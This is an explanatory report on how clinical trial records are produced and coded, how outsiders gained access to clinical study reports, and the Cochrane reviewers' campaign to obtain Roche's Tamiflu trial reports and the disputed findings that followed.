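# Independent access to clinical study reports and patient-level trial data

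## The records a clinical trial produces and who can see them

A clinical trial tests a medical treatment on people. The doctors who run the trial fill in forms about each participant. The drug company turns those forms into a dataset, analyses it, and writes a long report for the government agency that decides whether the drug may go on sale. The public usually sees only a medical journal article of about a dozen pages. Independent access to trial records means people outside the company and the agency can read the fuller records and check the published conclusions against them.

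The standard test of a new drug is the randomised placebo-controlled trial. Investigators, the doctors who run the trial at each hospital or clinic, randomly assign patients to the drug or to a placebo, a dummy treatment that looks the same. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in every other respect, so a later difference between them is evidence about the drug. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the investigators know who is taking the drug, so their expectations are less likely to influence the results.

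A trial's sponsor is the company or body that pays for it, runs it and holds its records. For a new medicine, the sponsor is normally the manufacturer. Regulators use the sponsor's trials to judge whether the medicine's benefits outweigh its harms. The main regulators in this report are the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Other researchers then write systematic reviews, which gather all the trials that bear on a question, assess their quality and often pool their results. These reviewers have mostly worked from journal articles. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012) argued in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* that this leaves reviewers' conclusions open to distortion when a sponsor has strong reasons to promote some results and suppress others.

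### One patient's result, from form to article

In a hypothetical trial, 300 people with chronic pain take a new drug and 300 take a placebo. After weeks of low mood, one woman on the drug swallows twenty painkillers. Emergency department staff watch her for a few hours and send her home without treatment, and she stays in the trial.

The woman's next visit to the investigator may be weeks away, and much of what happened can be lost before anyone writes it down. *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* (Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche, 2012) describes how. The patient may not mention the event, and what she does mention depends partly on whether the investigator asks an open question or reads out a list of symptoms. An investigator who sees no connection with the drug may also leave the event out. In this case, the investigator writes "took 20 painkillers on purpose, very low"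 on the woman's case report form, which records what happened to one participant.

The form goes to the sponsor, where a coder translates the entry into a standard dictionary term. This is called adverse event coding. An adverse event is any unwelcome medical event during the trial, whether or not the drug caused it. Nobody could count harms without coding, because investigators write in their own words, with abbreviations and spelling mistakes. *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries* (Proestel, Popat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "L hip pain", "painful right hip" and "hip pain w walking", which all become "Pain in hip". The usual dictionary is MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which has five levels. The lowest level contains more than 77,000 terms close to what an investigator might write. Each is linked to one "preferred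 term", the level at which sponsors often count events. Preferred terms are sorted into successively broader groups, the broadest of which are classes such as nervous system disorders.

Coding discards the investigator's wording, which is sometimes important. The manual that Schroll and colleagues examined told coders to enter an intentional overdose as an overdose, not as a suicide attempt. They were to enter a patient who "cut her own wrist" as a "self inflicted laceration" unless the investigator had clearly stated that she meant to kill herself. These rules sensibly keep coders from guessing at diagnoses, but they also make suicide attempts harder to find. In the invented trial, coders would record an "overdose" for the woman and for a second patient on the drug, and "self-inflicted lacerations" for two more patients on the drug who cut their wrists. No patient on the placebo overdosed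 or cut their wrists.

Coders also disagree, though there is little evidence on how often. Schroll and colleagues searched for studies that compared coders and found one. Two people coded the same 260 events and chose different preferred terms for 12% of them. They disagreed on only about 5% at a higher level of the dictionary, so many of the disagreements were between closely related terms. Both coders were using MedDRA for the first time, so the 12% figure is probably a poor guide to how often experienced coders disagree.

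The coded entries join the patient-level data, the dataset with a separate record for each participant. Statisticians then summarise these records as counts and averages, which mostly hide the choices they made along the way. In *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting System*, Zarin and Tse (2016) use the example of a cancer trial whose main outcome is the change in tumour size after three months. Researchers have to choose a type of scan and a way of measuring a tumour from it. They also have to decide what to do about unreadable images, whether to count patients who stopped treatment, and whether to report the average change or the share of patients whose tumours changed by more than a set amount. The trial's written plan may settle some of these questions in advance, and experts decide the rest as they go.

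Sponsors must also choose which adverse events to count. They generally include only events that are new or worse since treatment began, but Schroll and colleagues cite work that identified at least 26 ways of applying that rule. Depending on the method, the same test data gave between two and seven adverse events.

In the invented trial, the tables now have one line for overdose, with 2 of 300 patients on the drug (0.7%), and another for self-inflicted laceration, also 0.7%, and nobody adds them together. The same thing happens with ordinary complaints. If one investigator writes "insomnia" and another writes "trouble falling asleep", the two entries can end up under different preferred terms, and a table that lists them separately understates how many people slept badly. Proestel and colleagues describe 104 groupings of related terms that FDA staff built to help their reviewers combine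 such events.

The tables go into the clinical study report, the full report of one trial that the sponsor writes for regulators. Its layout follows an international guideline called E3, which FDA published in the United States as *Structure and Content of Clinical Study Reports* (1996). Under E3, the sponsor puts the complete table of adverse events towards the back and a shorter table in the main text, limited to relatively common events, for example those in at least 1% of the treated group. Both of the invented lines fall below 1%, so neither appears in the main text, although the four patients together make up 1.3%. The woman's overdose also doesn't count as a serious adverse event, because it did not involve death, a threat to life, admission to hospital, lasting disability or a birth defect. The sponsor therefore has no duty to write up her case as a serious event.

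Separately from the report, sponsors post summary results in public registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov. A registry entry should give every outcome the sponsor specified in advance and every serious adverse event, in fixed tables with no room for interpretation. It contains no individual records and few details of method, and it need not include the overdose, which did not count as serious.

The journal article comes last. Its authors choose which results to discuss, within a word limit. In the example, their table lists only events that at least 5% of patients had, and a sentence underneath describes other adverse events as uncommon. Every statement in the article is true, but readers can't tell from it that there were four cases of self-harm, all in the drug group. Chance alone would produce that split about one time in sixteen, so it doesn't show that the drug causes self-harm. A careful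 reader who knew of the cases would still want to look at the sponsor's other trials.

Journal articles leave out much of a trial's methods as well as its harms. *Benefits and harms of Risperidone and Paliperidone for treatment of patients with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder* (2021) found that 80% of the clinical study reports for its antipsychotic trials explained how staff kept the next treatment assignment hidden, compared with 33% of the articles and 3% of the registry entries.

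### What a clinical study report contains

Regulators and the drug industry from Europe, Japan and the United States completed the E3 guideline in November 1995 through the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), where they agree common requirements. A sponsor that follows E3 should supply enough individual data and statistical detail "to allow replication of the critical analyses" if a regulator wishes.

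The lengths below are medians across 78 reports on 14 medicines, dated 1991 to 2011, for the parts whose length is known.

| Part of the report | Median pages | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Synopsis | 5 | What the sponsor regarded as the main results |
| Efficacy chapter | 13.5 | Which patients each analysis of benefit included |
| Safety chapter | 17 | How the sponsor interpreted the harms |
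| Attached tables | 337 | Rare events and secondary results absent from the main text |
| Protocol and its amendments | 62 | Whether the trial and its outcomes match the plan, and when the plan changed |
| Statistical analysis plan | 15 | Whether the sponsor ran the analyses it had intended to run |
| Blank case report form | 133 | What investigators had to ask and record |
| Individual efficacy listings | 447 | Whether the totals follow from the patients' own results |
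| Individual safety listings | 109.5 | Whether each coded term fits the investigator's words |

The protocol is the plan that the sponsor writes before the first patient enrols, and amendments are later changes to it. The timing of a change matters most because someone who has already seen the results can make whichever outcome looks best the main one. E3 therefore requires sponsors to state when each change took place, who decided on it and what data those people had seen. If the protocol named no main outcome, the sponsor has to explain how and when it picked one. The statistical documentation lets readers check the analysis in the same way, for example by seeing whether the sponsor handled data from patients who dropped out as it had planned.

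The blank forms in the report are long, but they help readers interpret a count of zero for a symptom. They show whether every investigator had to ask about the symptom or the form had no place to record it.

The individual listings show the patient-level data behind the totals. One lists every patient who left the trial early, with the reason, and another lists everyone the sponsor excluded from the efficacy analysis. The adverse event listing gives both the dictionary term and the investigator's original term for each event. For the woman in the example, it would show "overdose" beside "took 20 painkillers on purpose, very low". The sponsor also writes short narratives for deaths and other serious events of special interest. These include the investigator's and the sponsor's opinions on the cause, which may differ.

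Whole reports vary widely in length. The pages that outsiders could obtain for these 78 ranged from 9 to 15,440 per report, with a median of 644 and a mean of 1,854. The full report of CAPRIE, a trial comparing the blood thinner clopidogrel with aspirin, has 8,805 pages for every page of its journal article. Small trials produce much shorter reports. Those behind *Diclofenac Potassium in Acute Postoperative Pain and Dysmenorrhoea* (2018) averaged 181 pages, compared with 13 published pages, and the extra detail showed that the trials were sounder than the articles had made them look. The 78 reports are not a random sample because there is no register of clinical study reports to draw one from.

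Nearly all of these page counts are also too low, because the available reports are rarely complete. E3 allows sponsors to withhold some appendices until a regulator asks for them. ICH's *E3 Q&As (R1)* (2012) later clarified that reviewers would always need certain documents, including the protocol, the statistical methods and the sample forms. Outsiders have had less access than reviewers. Of the 78 reports, 73 listed a protocol in their contents, but only 40 came with one that an outsider could open.

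### Access to the report, the data and the forms

People who ask for "the data" from a trial may mean the clinical study report, the patient-level data or the completed case report forms. Campaigners and companies have often misunderstood each other because they meant different records. What an outsider can find out depends heavily on which of these they get.

A reader of the clinical study report can compare the trial with its plan and find results that no journal published. If the individual listings are included, the reader can also check how the sponsor coded a particular event, but only 29 of the 78 reports came with individual listings that outsiders could read. The listings are printouts, so the reader would have to copy thousands of lines back into a computer to reanalyse them.

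Patient-level data come as computer files, so an analyst can rerun the statistics, treat missing results differently or combine patients from several trials. But the files may contain only data that have already been coded. Zarin and Tse pointed out that prominent data-sharing proposals would have released only the coded or analysis-ready dataset, in which a miscoded harm stays miscoded however good the new analysis is. An analyst with such a file for the invented trial could count the overdoses and lacerations together, if they thought to, but could not tell whether the woman had meant to take too many pills.

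The analyst needs the woman's case report form for that, or at least a listing that preserves its wording. Recoding harms from scratch requires the forms themselves, as the reanalysis of suicidal events in Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, later showed. Forms are also the hardest records to get and the most laborious to use. Sixteen of the 78 reports mentioned a section of completed forms, but outsiders could see that section in only one, where it ran to 765 pages for 16 people. E3 calls only for the forms of patients who died, had another serious adverse event or withdrew because of an adverse event, plus any others a regulator wants. The woman in the example had no serious adverse event and did not withdraw because of one, so her form would be included only if a regulator wanted it.

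Even complete access to all three for one trial would tell a reviewer nothing about a related trial that the sponsor never disclosed. Zarin and Tse therefore put public registration of every trial at the base of their scheme, with summary results above it and patient-level data at the top. Without a list of the trials, outsiders with raw data may reanalyse only the ones that a sponsor was willing to show them.

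### Who held the records before 2010

The sponsor had all the forms, the dataset, the tables and the report. Investigators could see their own patients' records. Regulators had less than the sponsor, and the amount varied by agency.

The FDA asked for the most records. Under E3, it required archival listings of all individual patient data, and its statisticians could ask for data in computer-readable form. EMA's assessors have worked mainly from summaries and clinical study reports, in a format that does not allow further analysis. EMA let companies leave out several appendices, including individual patient data and case report forms, if they could produce them within 48 hours of a request. It did not start piloting the submission of patient-level data until September 2022, according to Psarelli (2025), in *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot*.

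Neither the FDA nor EMA normally released the trial records it held. Companies submitted their trials on the understanding that regulators would keep trade secrets confidential, and regulators extended this protection to clinical study reports. The FDA maintained that the Freedom of Information Act, passed in 1966, did not cover test data on safety and effectiveness. It published more and more of its own reviews of drug applications, but anyone who wanted other documents had to file a request and could wait months or years. This began to change in November 2010, when EMA announced that it intended to release clinical study reports once it had reached a decision on a drug.

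Until then, an outsider who wanted to read a report generally needed the sponsor's cooperation, which some obtained. *Tolerability and adverse events in clinical trials of celecoxib* (2005) drew on Pfizer's own trial reports on its painkiller. Pfizer provided a grant for the review and a Pfizer employee was among the authors, but the terms left them free to publish whatever they concluded. Public bodies also had to ask for reports, and IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medicines, relied on companies to provide them voluntarily. *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* (2013) covered 268 trials from IQWiG's assessments, and the institute never received a full report for 167 of them.

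Most researchers never asked for clinical study reports. As late as 2012, Doshi and colleagues knew of only three other independent groups that had based a systematic review mainly on these reports and similar regulatory documents. This was partly because the reports were long and hard to get, and partly because few researchers outside the regulatory agencies had heard of them.

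## How Cochrane reviewers obtained the Tamiflu reports

Tamiflu is Roche's brand name for oseltamivir, an influenza drug that the FDA approved in 1999. Governments later stockpiled it for a pandemic, expecting it to prevent pneumonia and keep people out of hospital while manufacturers produced a vaccine. That expectation came largely from one journal article about ten Roche trials. The Cochrane reviewers who tried to check it needed about four years to get the full trial reports.

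### The 2003 analysis and its influence

Kaiser, Wat and colleagues (2003), in *Impact of oseltamivir treatment on influenza-related lower respiratory tract complications and hospitalizations*, pooled ten placebo-controlled trials with 3,564 participants who had a flu-like illness. Among participants with confirmed influenza, 4.6% of those on oseltamivir and 10.3% of those on placebo developed a lower respiratory complication, such as bronchitis or pneumonia, that led to antibiotic treatment. Nine of 1,350 patients on oseltamivir (0.7%) were hospitalized for any reason, compared with 18 of 1,063 on placebo (1.7%), so the hospitalization result was based on 27 people. Participants without influenza did about equally well on either treatment.

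Public health agencies relied heavily on these figures. The US government's 2005 pandemic plan assumed that treatment would cut hospital admissions by about half. Jefferson, Doshi and Heneghan (2014), in *Tamiflu, Relenza, and influenza*, traced key assumptions in the plan to the Kaiser article. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also cited the article. The United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu before the 2009 pandemic. The British government spent £424 million on the drug between 2006-07 and 2012-13, according to the UK Parliament's *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works* (2014).

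Cochrane, an international network of researchers who write systematic reviews, also accepted the result. Its reviewers reported in *Antivirals for influenza in healthy adults* (2006) that oseltamivir reduced the odds of lower respiratory complications by about two-thirds. They took that figure from Kaiser and colleagues without seeing the trials.

### A reader's comment and the first requests

A new influenza strain began spreading in April 2009, and that July a British public funder commissioned an update of the Cochrane review. Tom Jefferson, the physician who led it, told the team he expected to find nothing new about effectiveness. Two days later, a Japanese paediatrician named Keiji Hayashi sent Cochrane a comment, which *Complications* (Cohen, 2009) later printed. Hayashi pointed out that only two of the ten trials had appeared as full articles in peer-reviewed journals. The other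 eight were available only as conference material or data in Roche's files. Four of the article's authors were Roche employees, and another was a paid consultant to the company.

Hayashi had also compared the two published trials with the other eight. In the published trials, the odds of a complication were 1.8 times as high on placebo as on the drug, a difference that chance could explain. In the other eight, the odds were 4.4 times as high. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from trials that nobody outside the company could examine properly.

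Doshi (2009), a member of the review team, described the team's requests in *Neuraminidase inhibitors*. In August, Jefferson asked the Kaiser authors for their files. They replied that they no longer had them and that he should contact Roche. He also wrote to the two published trials' authors. Only one replied, and also referred him to Roche.

Jefferson asked Roche for the data in early September. On 2 October the company offered to share data if he signed a confidentiality agreement. The agreement would have made everything Roche disclosed confidential and required Jefferson "not to disclose ... the existence and terms of this Agreement". A systematic review has to say where its data came from and let readers check them, so the team could hardly have published a useful one under this agreement. Jefferson asked for clarification on 3 October, but Roche never provided it.

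Roche then gave a different reason, saying that another independent group was starting a similar analysis with the same reports and that Cochrane's request might conflict with it. On 21 October, without explanation, Roche emailed seven excerpts of 10 to 17 pages from its reports on the Kaiser trials. The excerpts had too little detail to verify the claim about complications. The review's deadline passed, and the team dropped the Kaiser analysis. In *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults*, Jefferson and colleagues (2009) concluded that a lack of good data had undermined the earlier finding.

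### What Roche promised and what it released

The BMJ, a British medical journal, published the updated review on 8 December 2009, together with Doshi's account and its joint investigation with Channel 4 News. In the same issue, Smith (2009), *Roche replies to the authors of the Cochrane Review on oseltamivir*, wrote on Roche's behalf that full reports for the trials would "shortly" be available behind a password for genuine scientific investigation. Smith said that companies did not routinely publish trial reports when Roche ran these studies, and that the European, American and Japanese regulators had accepted them. He also complained that Jefferson, a paid consultant to Roche in the late 1990s, had pursued the matter through a television company instead of approaching Roche directly. Doshi's dated account shows that Jefferson had been writing to Roche since early September, although journalists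 had also been asking questions.

Roche released about 3,200 pages covering all ten trials, but no complete report. Its full reports had four or five parts, which it called modules, and it supplied only the first. The protocols, their amendments and the original analysis plans were missing. Doshi and colleagues later admitted that the reviewers did not notice this at once. The reviewers had little experience with such reports, so they could not easily tell how much a complete one should contain. Roche said it had understood from letters in March 2010 that they were satisfied.

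Even the first modules made the reviewers distrust the published articles. The modules listed ten serious adverse events in the two published trials. One article had not mentioned serious adverse events, and the other had said that none were related to the drug. In *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2011) announced that the next version of the review would ignore journal articles and use clinical study reports. The reviewers also asked Roche for the reports of other Tamiflu trials they had identified.

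### Roche's reasons for withholding the rest

Roche refused for the next year and a half, mainly on the grounds that the reviewers already had enough. It told them in January 2011 that they had all the trial data they required, and in April that a review did not need more detail. This argument was weak because the reviewers still had no protocols to check the results against.

Roche also cited patient confidentiality and intellectual property. Privacy was a legitimate concern, but it did not explain why Roche withheld protocols and analysis plans, which do not describe individual patients. Roche eventually released the full reports with small redactions that hid the identities of participants and investigators, so it could have protected privacy this way earlier.

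In a letter in August 2010, Roche questioned the reviewers' independence. It said one of them had made incorrect statements about Tamiflu at an official inquiry, some had published unsound articles on the drug, and the team was copying journalists into its emails. Doshi and colleagues asked for specifics and said they never received a direct answer. In the same letter, Roche asked to see the team's analysis plan before it would consider the additional trials. This was a reasonable request, since a plan fixed in advance makes it harder for hostile reviewers to pick the results that suit them. The team sent its published protocol in December. Roche still refused, saying that many of the additional trials were small studies in healthy volunteers and that it had already published or summarised others.

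Roche did give fuller access to researchers who accepted its terms. *Roche responds* (Cohen, 2012) printed the company's answers in full. In them, Roche said it had given two Harvard academics electronic datasets, protocols and study reports under a signed agreement. The academics confirmed Kaiser's result on complications.

Roche's last argument was that regulators should judge a drug's benefits and risks, and that it had made full data available to them. The reviewers were able to test the claim about the data when the European regulator gave them access to its files.

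### The request to the European Medicines Agency

As part of its move towards openness at the end of 2010, EMA accepted a ruling in favour of access from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies. The reviewers filed a freedom of information request and in 2011 received tens of thousands of pages. Jefferson wrote on the Open Knowledge Foundation's blog that these were incomplete reports of 16 Tamiflu trials and that EMA had nothing more to give.

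EMA told the reviewers that it had never received full reports for at least 15 of the trials, apparently because it had not asked for them. Roche had made the data "available" in the sense that a regulator could have requested them. The World Health Organization had also lacked the full reports when it recommended the drug. Roche told Cohen that the organisation had not specifically asked for them. The reviewers used the European files and FDA documents for an updated review in January 2012.

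### Why the FDA and EMA disagreed

The EMA and the FDA had reached opposite conclusions about complications. The European label said Tamiflu reduced lower respiratory complications treated with antibiotics from 12.7% to 8.6%. The American label said nobody had shown the drug to prevent serious bacterial complications, and in 2000 the FDA cited Roche for breaking the law by claiming otherwise. Roche's websites differed in the same way. In 2009 its global site advertised a 67% reduction in secondary complications, while its site for American readers said Tamiflu had no proven effect on pneumonia.

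According to Roche, the difference came from what each agency accepted as a complication. The FDA would not rely on a doctor's clinical diagnosis of pneumonia, bronchitis or sinusitis. It wanted objective evidence, such as a chest X-ray for pneumonia, and Roche had not collected any in its trials. Other agencies accepted the diagnoses. This matters because a drug that eases a patient's cough could make a doctor less likely to diagnose bronchitis and prescribe an antibiotic, even if it prevents no infections.

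The published figures also suggest that the number of complications counted depended on how a complication was defined. The European label used groups of 1,063 and 1,350 patients, the same sizes as Kaiser's groups with confirmed influenza. Yet it reported more complications in both groups than Kaiser did, and a reduction of about a third rather than Kaiser's 55%.

The agencies also had different amounts of trial documentation. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that the FDA had reviewed the trials in perhaps more detail than anyone outside Roche, while EMA worked from incomplete reports. But the FDA approved the drug without considering the largest treatment trial, one of Kaiser's ten, which Roche said was still recruiting when it assembled its application. The X-ray requirement explains the agencies' disagreement better than the difference in documentation does, and there is no way to know whether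 EMA would have decided differently with complete reports.

The FDA's more cautious judgement had little effect on American pandemic policy. The CDC and the health department followed the Kaiser article, and Doshi and colleagues found no sign that the FDA had ever challenged either agency.

### The public campaign and the full release

By 2012 the reviewers knew of at least 123 trials of oseltamivir. Roche had still not published 60% of the patient data from its completed phase III treatment trials, the large late-stage trials run to win approval. In October the BMJ launched a website to press Roche for the reports. The site published the emails and letters between Jefferson and the company going back to September 2009, so anyone could compare Roche's changing reasons for withholding them with its original promise (Payne, 2012, *Tamiflu: the battle for secret drug data*).

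The journal's editor, Fiona Godlee, also wrote to John Bell, a prominent British scientist on Roche's board. In the *Open letter to Roche about oseltamivir trial data* (2012), she argued that the directors were responsible for the company's behaviour, "as individuals and collectively". Bell passed the letter to Roche, which told the trade publication BioCentury (*Roche infectious news*) that it rejected Godlee's account, had supplied 3,200 pages, and had offered a confidentiality agreement that the researchers declined to sign.

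Infection Control Today reported that Sarah Wollaston, a doctor and Conservative MP, had by then raised the issue of missing trial data in Parliament and that a health minister had agreed to meet experts. MPs' questions also led to *Access to clinical trial info and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013), an inquiry by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

Roche changed its position in 2013. Fierce Biotech's *Roche launches new process for accessing clinical trial data* describes its new policy of supporting the release of study reports through regulators and supplying any that regulators could not provide. According to Medical Xpress' *Cochrane group skeptical about latest Roche pledges* (2013), Roche promised the full Tamiflu reports in March, apparently with conditions, and the reviewers were sceptical. They received the complete reports late that year, without restrictions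 on their use.

GlaxoSmithKline, which makes the similar drug Relenza, also gave the reviewers its reports after a parallel campaign. In April 2014 the reviewers published all 107 reports on the two drugs online, about 150,000 pages in total, along with a new review that found no convincing evidence that Tamiflu reduced hospital admissions.

### Which pressures worked

| Pressure | Time | Result |
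|---|---|---|
| Letters to the trials' authors | August 2009 | Referrals to Roche |
| Private requests to Roche | About seven weeks in autumn 2009 | Seven short excerpts |
| BMJ and Channel 4 investigation | Weeks, around December 2009 | A promise of full reports, then about 3,200 pages |
| Further private letters to Roche | January 2010 to April 2011 | No further reports |
| Request to EMA | Less than a year, after the Ombudsman's ruling | Incomplete reports of 16 trials |
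| Published letters, open letter and questions in Parliament | Five months to a new pledge, about a year to delivery | Full reports |

In MDedge's *New data question oseltamivir's influenza efficacy, safety*, Jefferson said that neither company would have cooperated if the BMJ had not become involved. The timing supports this for Roche. Both of its substantial releases followed publicity, and private letters in between produced nothing. But EMA had already said that it meant to publish study reports itself, so by 2013 Roche might soon have lost control of the documents anyway. The press campaign, the political pressure and the change at EMA overlapped too much to separate their effects.

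The Tamiflu team had the support of a major journal and was asking about a drug on which governments had spent billions during a pandemic. Few other reviewers could count on such help. The request to EMA needed much less support and did not depend on Roche's cooperation, but the agency could release only what it had collected.

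## What the Tamiflu reports changed, and what remains disputed

Jefferson and colleagues based their April 2014 review of Tamiflu and Relenza on more than 160,000 pages of clinical study reports and regulators' comments. They analysed 20 trials of oseltamivir (Tamiflu), with 9,623 participants, and 26 trials of zanamivir (Relenza), with 14,628. They found that oseltamivir shortened a flu-like illness in adults by less than a day and made more of them vomit. They found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital, and they could not tell whether it prevented pneumonia.

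### How the reviewers worked from reports

The Tamiflu team first had to work out which trials existed, whereas a review of journal articles can start from a database search. The manufacturers ran most of the trials in the late 1990s, before registration became normal, so the team compiled a list from earlier reviews, regulatory files and letters to the companies. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for influenza* (Heneghan, Onakpoya and colleagues, 2016) is the team's fullest account of this work. Compiling the list took one researcher 20 days, and reading and annotating the FDA's files on oseltamivir took another 28.

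Pairs of reviewers then reconstructed each trial from its report. They checked whether the record was complete, internally consistent and consistent with outside documents. Fifty-three trials entered this stage and 46 went on to the statistical analysis.

The reviewers rated the oseltamivir trials less favorably once they had the full reports. They had first rated the trials for risk of bias, meaning flaws that could push a result in one direction, using Roche's core reports, which lack most of the appendices. With the full reports, they changed 34 of 62 "low risk" ratings and 28 of 42 "unclear" ratings to "high risk". No "high risk" rating improved. The same team made both sets of ratings. Both sets were based on company reports, so the comparison doesn't measure how far the journal articles misled anyone.

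Some of the worse ratings may reflect poor paperwork. The team closely examined 15 full oseltamivir reports while designing its rating method. Only one contained a protocol that predated the first patient's enrolment, and only two had an analysis plan that clearly did. None gave a clear date for unblinding, when the sponsor learns who received which treatment. Without that date, readers can't rule out that Roche changed its plans after seeing the results, though its absence doesn't prove that Roche did so.

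### What they found

In adults, oseltamivir cut the average time until symptoms first eased from 7 days to 6.3, a difference of 16.8 hours (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 25.1). Otherwise healthy children improved 29 hours sooner (95% confidence interval 12 to 47), while children with asthma showed no clear benefit.

The table gives the other main results for adults. A relative risk below 1 means the event was less common on oseltamivir, and an interval that includes 1 means chance could explain the difference.

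| Outcome | Participants | Per 1,000 on placebo | Per 1,000 on oseltamivir | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission, treatment trials | 4,394 | 18 | 17 | 0.92 (0.57 to 1.50) |
| Unverified pneumonia, treatment trials | 4,452 | 22 | 12 | 0.55 (0.33 to 0.90) |
| Nausea, treatment trials | 4,452 | 64 | 101 | 1.57 (1.14 to 2.15) |
| Vomiting, treatment trials | 4,452 | 32 | 77 | 2.43 (1.75 to 3.38) |
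| Influenza with symptoms, prevention trials | 2,479 | 55 | 25 | 0.45 (0.30 to 0.67) |
| Psychiatric events, prevention trials | 3,434 | 13 | 23 | 1.80 (1.05 to 3.08) |

The findings on symptom relief, nausea and vomiting, and the prevention of influenza with symptoms remained well supported. Governments had also hoped that the drug would slow a pandemic by stopping infected people from passing on the virus, but the trials barely tested this. Roche based its claim about transmission on a trial in households where one person already had influenza. The investigators gave oseltamivir or placebo to that person's contacts and left the sick person untreated, so the trial could not show whether treating patients makes them less infectious. They also tested only contacts with symptoms for the virus, so they would have missed anyone infected without symptoms.

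The psychiatric result is much weaker. It rests on psychiatric events in 44 of 2,000 people on oseltamivir and 19 of 1,434 on placebo, and the lower end of its confidence interval is close to 1. The treatment trials showed no increase overall (relative risk 0.93, 0.43 to 2.03). In the two that tested two doses, 9 of 447 patients on double the standard dose had a psychiatric event, compared with 1 of 448 on the standard dose and 3 of 439 on placebo. These two trials give some evidence of harm at the high dose but none at the dose doctors prescribe. Heneghan and colleagues suggested that influenza might have masked psychiatric harms in the treatment trials, which is possible but hard to check.

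In the prevention trials, one patient on oseltamivir became severely confused on day 27 and went into hospital. The confusion cleared when the patient stopped taking the drug, and returned on day 32 after the patient restarted it. Roche's study report misclassified the first episode as "mental impairment", and a journal later published a correction. The reviewers found some errors of this kind only by checking the summary tables against the individual patient listings.

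### Why the pneumonia result is uncertain

A relative risk of 0.55 looks like a substantial benefit. If it is right, treating 100 adults would prevent one case of pneumonia. A reader who saw only this figure in an article might reasonably conclude that the drug works against pneumonia.

The figure comes from 66 cases among 4,452 people: 27 among 2,694 on oseltamivir and 39 among 1,758 on placebo. The blank case report forms show that investigators found these cases by asking patients whether they had had pneumonia or another listed illness since the trial began. They ticked yes or no, and filled in a further form if the answer was yes. None of the study reports defines pneumonia or explains how an investigator's description became a dictionary term. Some forms had space for a chest X-ray, but the reports on oseltamivir treatment contain no X-ray results. Pneumonia was not a main outcome in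 any of the trials, which may be why nobody defined it.

The missing definition could have created a false benefit only if investigators diagnosed pneumonia more readily in patients on placebo. Wrongly diagnosing it equally often in both groups would have made the drug look less effective than it was. Investigators might have diagnosed it more readily in the placebo group because the drug eased coughs, as with bronchitis, or because they guessed who was taking the drug, since the placebo did not look identical to it in 11 of the oseltamivir studies. Nobody has shown that either affected the diagnoses.

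The reviewers then compared trials by type of form. In six trials with general forms, 15 of 2,133 patients on oseltamivir and 21 of 1,183 on placebo had pneumonia (relative risk 0.44, 0.22 to 0.88). In five trials with a more detailed diagnostic form, the numbers were 12 of 561 and 18 of 575 (0.69, 0.33 to 1.44). The reviewers emphasised that the second result was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence against the drug. With only 30 cases, those five trials could easily have missed a real effect. Even if the drug worked equally well in both sets of trials, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large between their relative risks about 38% of the time.

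A broader comparison supports the reviewers better. Across 32 trials of both drugs, pneumonia was about half as common among patients given a drug in trials where the method of diagnosis was unclear (relative risk 0.51, 0.35 to 0.75), but there was no difference in trials where investigators collected objective evidence (1.01, 0.69 to 1.47). Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between these results (p = 0.025). But the analysis combines two drugs, adults with children, and treatment with prevention, and the trials with better diagnosis may have differed in other ways.

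Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the treatment trials do not settle whether the drugs prevent complications, and that seems right. The full reports cast doubt on a benefit that had appeared firm, but did not disprove it, because they lacked the evidence needed to check the diagnoses.

### All patients or only those with influenza

Roche disputed the review's conclusions, and the most serious challenge came from a reanalysis of largely the same trials. *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (Dobson, Whitley and colleagues, 2015) combined patient-level data on 4,328 people from nine published and unpublished Roche trials. Among those with laboratory-confirmed influenza, symptoms eased about 25 hours sooner on oseltamivir. Lower respiratory complications that led to antibiotics affected 4.9% of patients on the drug and 8.7% on placebo (relative risk 0.56, 0.42 to 0.75). Of those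 on the drug, 0.6% were admitted to hospital, compared with 1.7% on placebo (relative risk 0.37, 0.17 to 0.81).

CEBM (2015), from the Oxford centre for evidence-based medicine where several of the Cochrane reviewers worked, drew attention to the funding of the analysis by Dobson and colleagues, which came from Roche as an unrestricted grant through a foundation called the Multiparty Group for Advice on Science. Roche also supplied the data and answered questions about them. Dobson and colleagues stated that neither Roche nor the foundation had any part in the analysis, the interpretation or the decision to publish. The Cochrane side also had interests to declare. Jefferson had done work for Roche in the past, and in 2014 a legal team working on a case about Tamiflu retained him as a scientific adviser.

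The two teams disagree mainly over which patients to count. Funding probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement, because their results agree closely wherever they measured the same thing. Both put the relative risk of vomiting at 2.43. When Dobson and colleagues included every randomised patient, they found that symptoms eased 17.8 hours sooner, compared with the reviewers' 16.8.

All the patients in these trials had a flu-like illness, but about a third of those in the Kaiser analysis did not have influenza. A drug that blocks the influenza virus shouldn't help someone with a different infection, so including these patients makes the drug look less effective against influenza than it is. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* makes this objection to the Cochrane review. Dobson and colleagues found no benefit in patients without confirmed influenza, which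 is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' claim that the drug's effect on symptoms is "non-specific". The reviewers' direct comparison of infected and uninfected patients was for zanamivir, a different drug.

Jefferson and colleagues counted all patients, whether or not they had confirmed influenza, partly because doctors in many countries prescribe oseltamivir without testing for it. The result for all patients is therefore closer to what happens in practice. This argument is weaker where quick tests are available.

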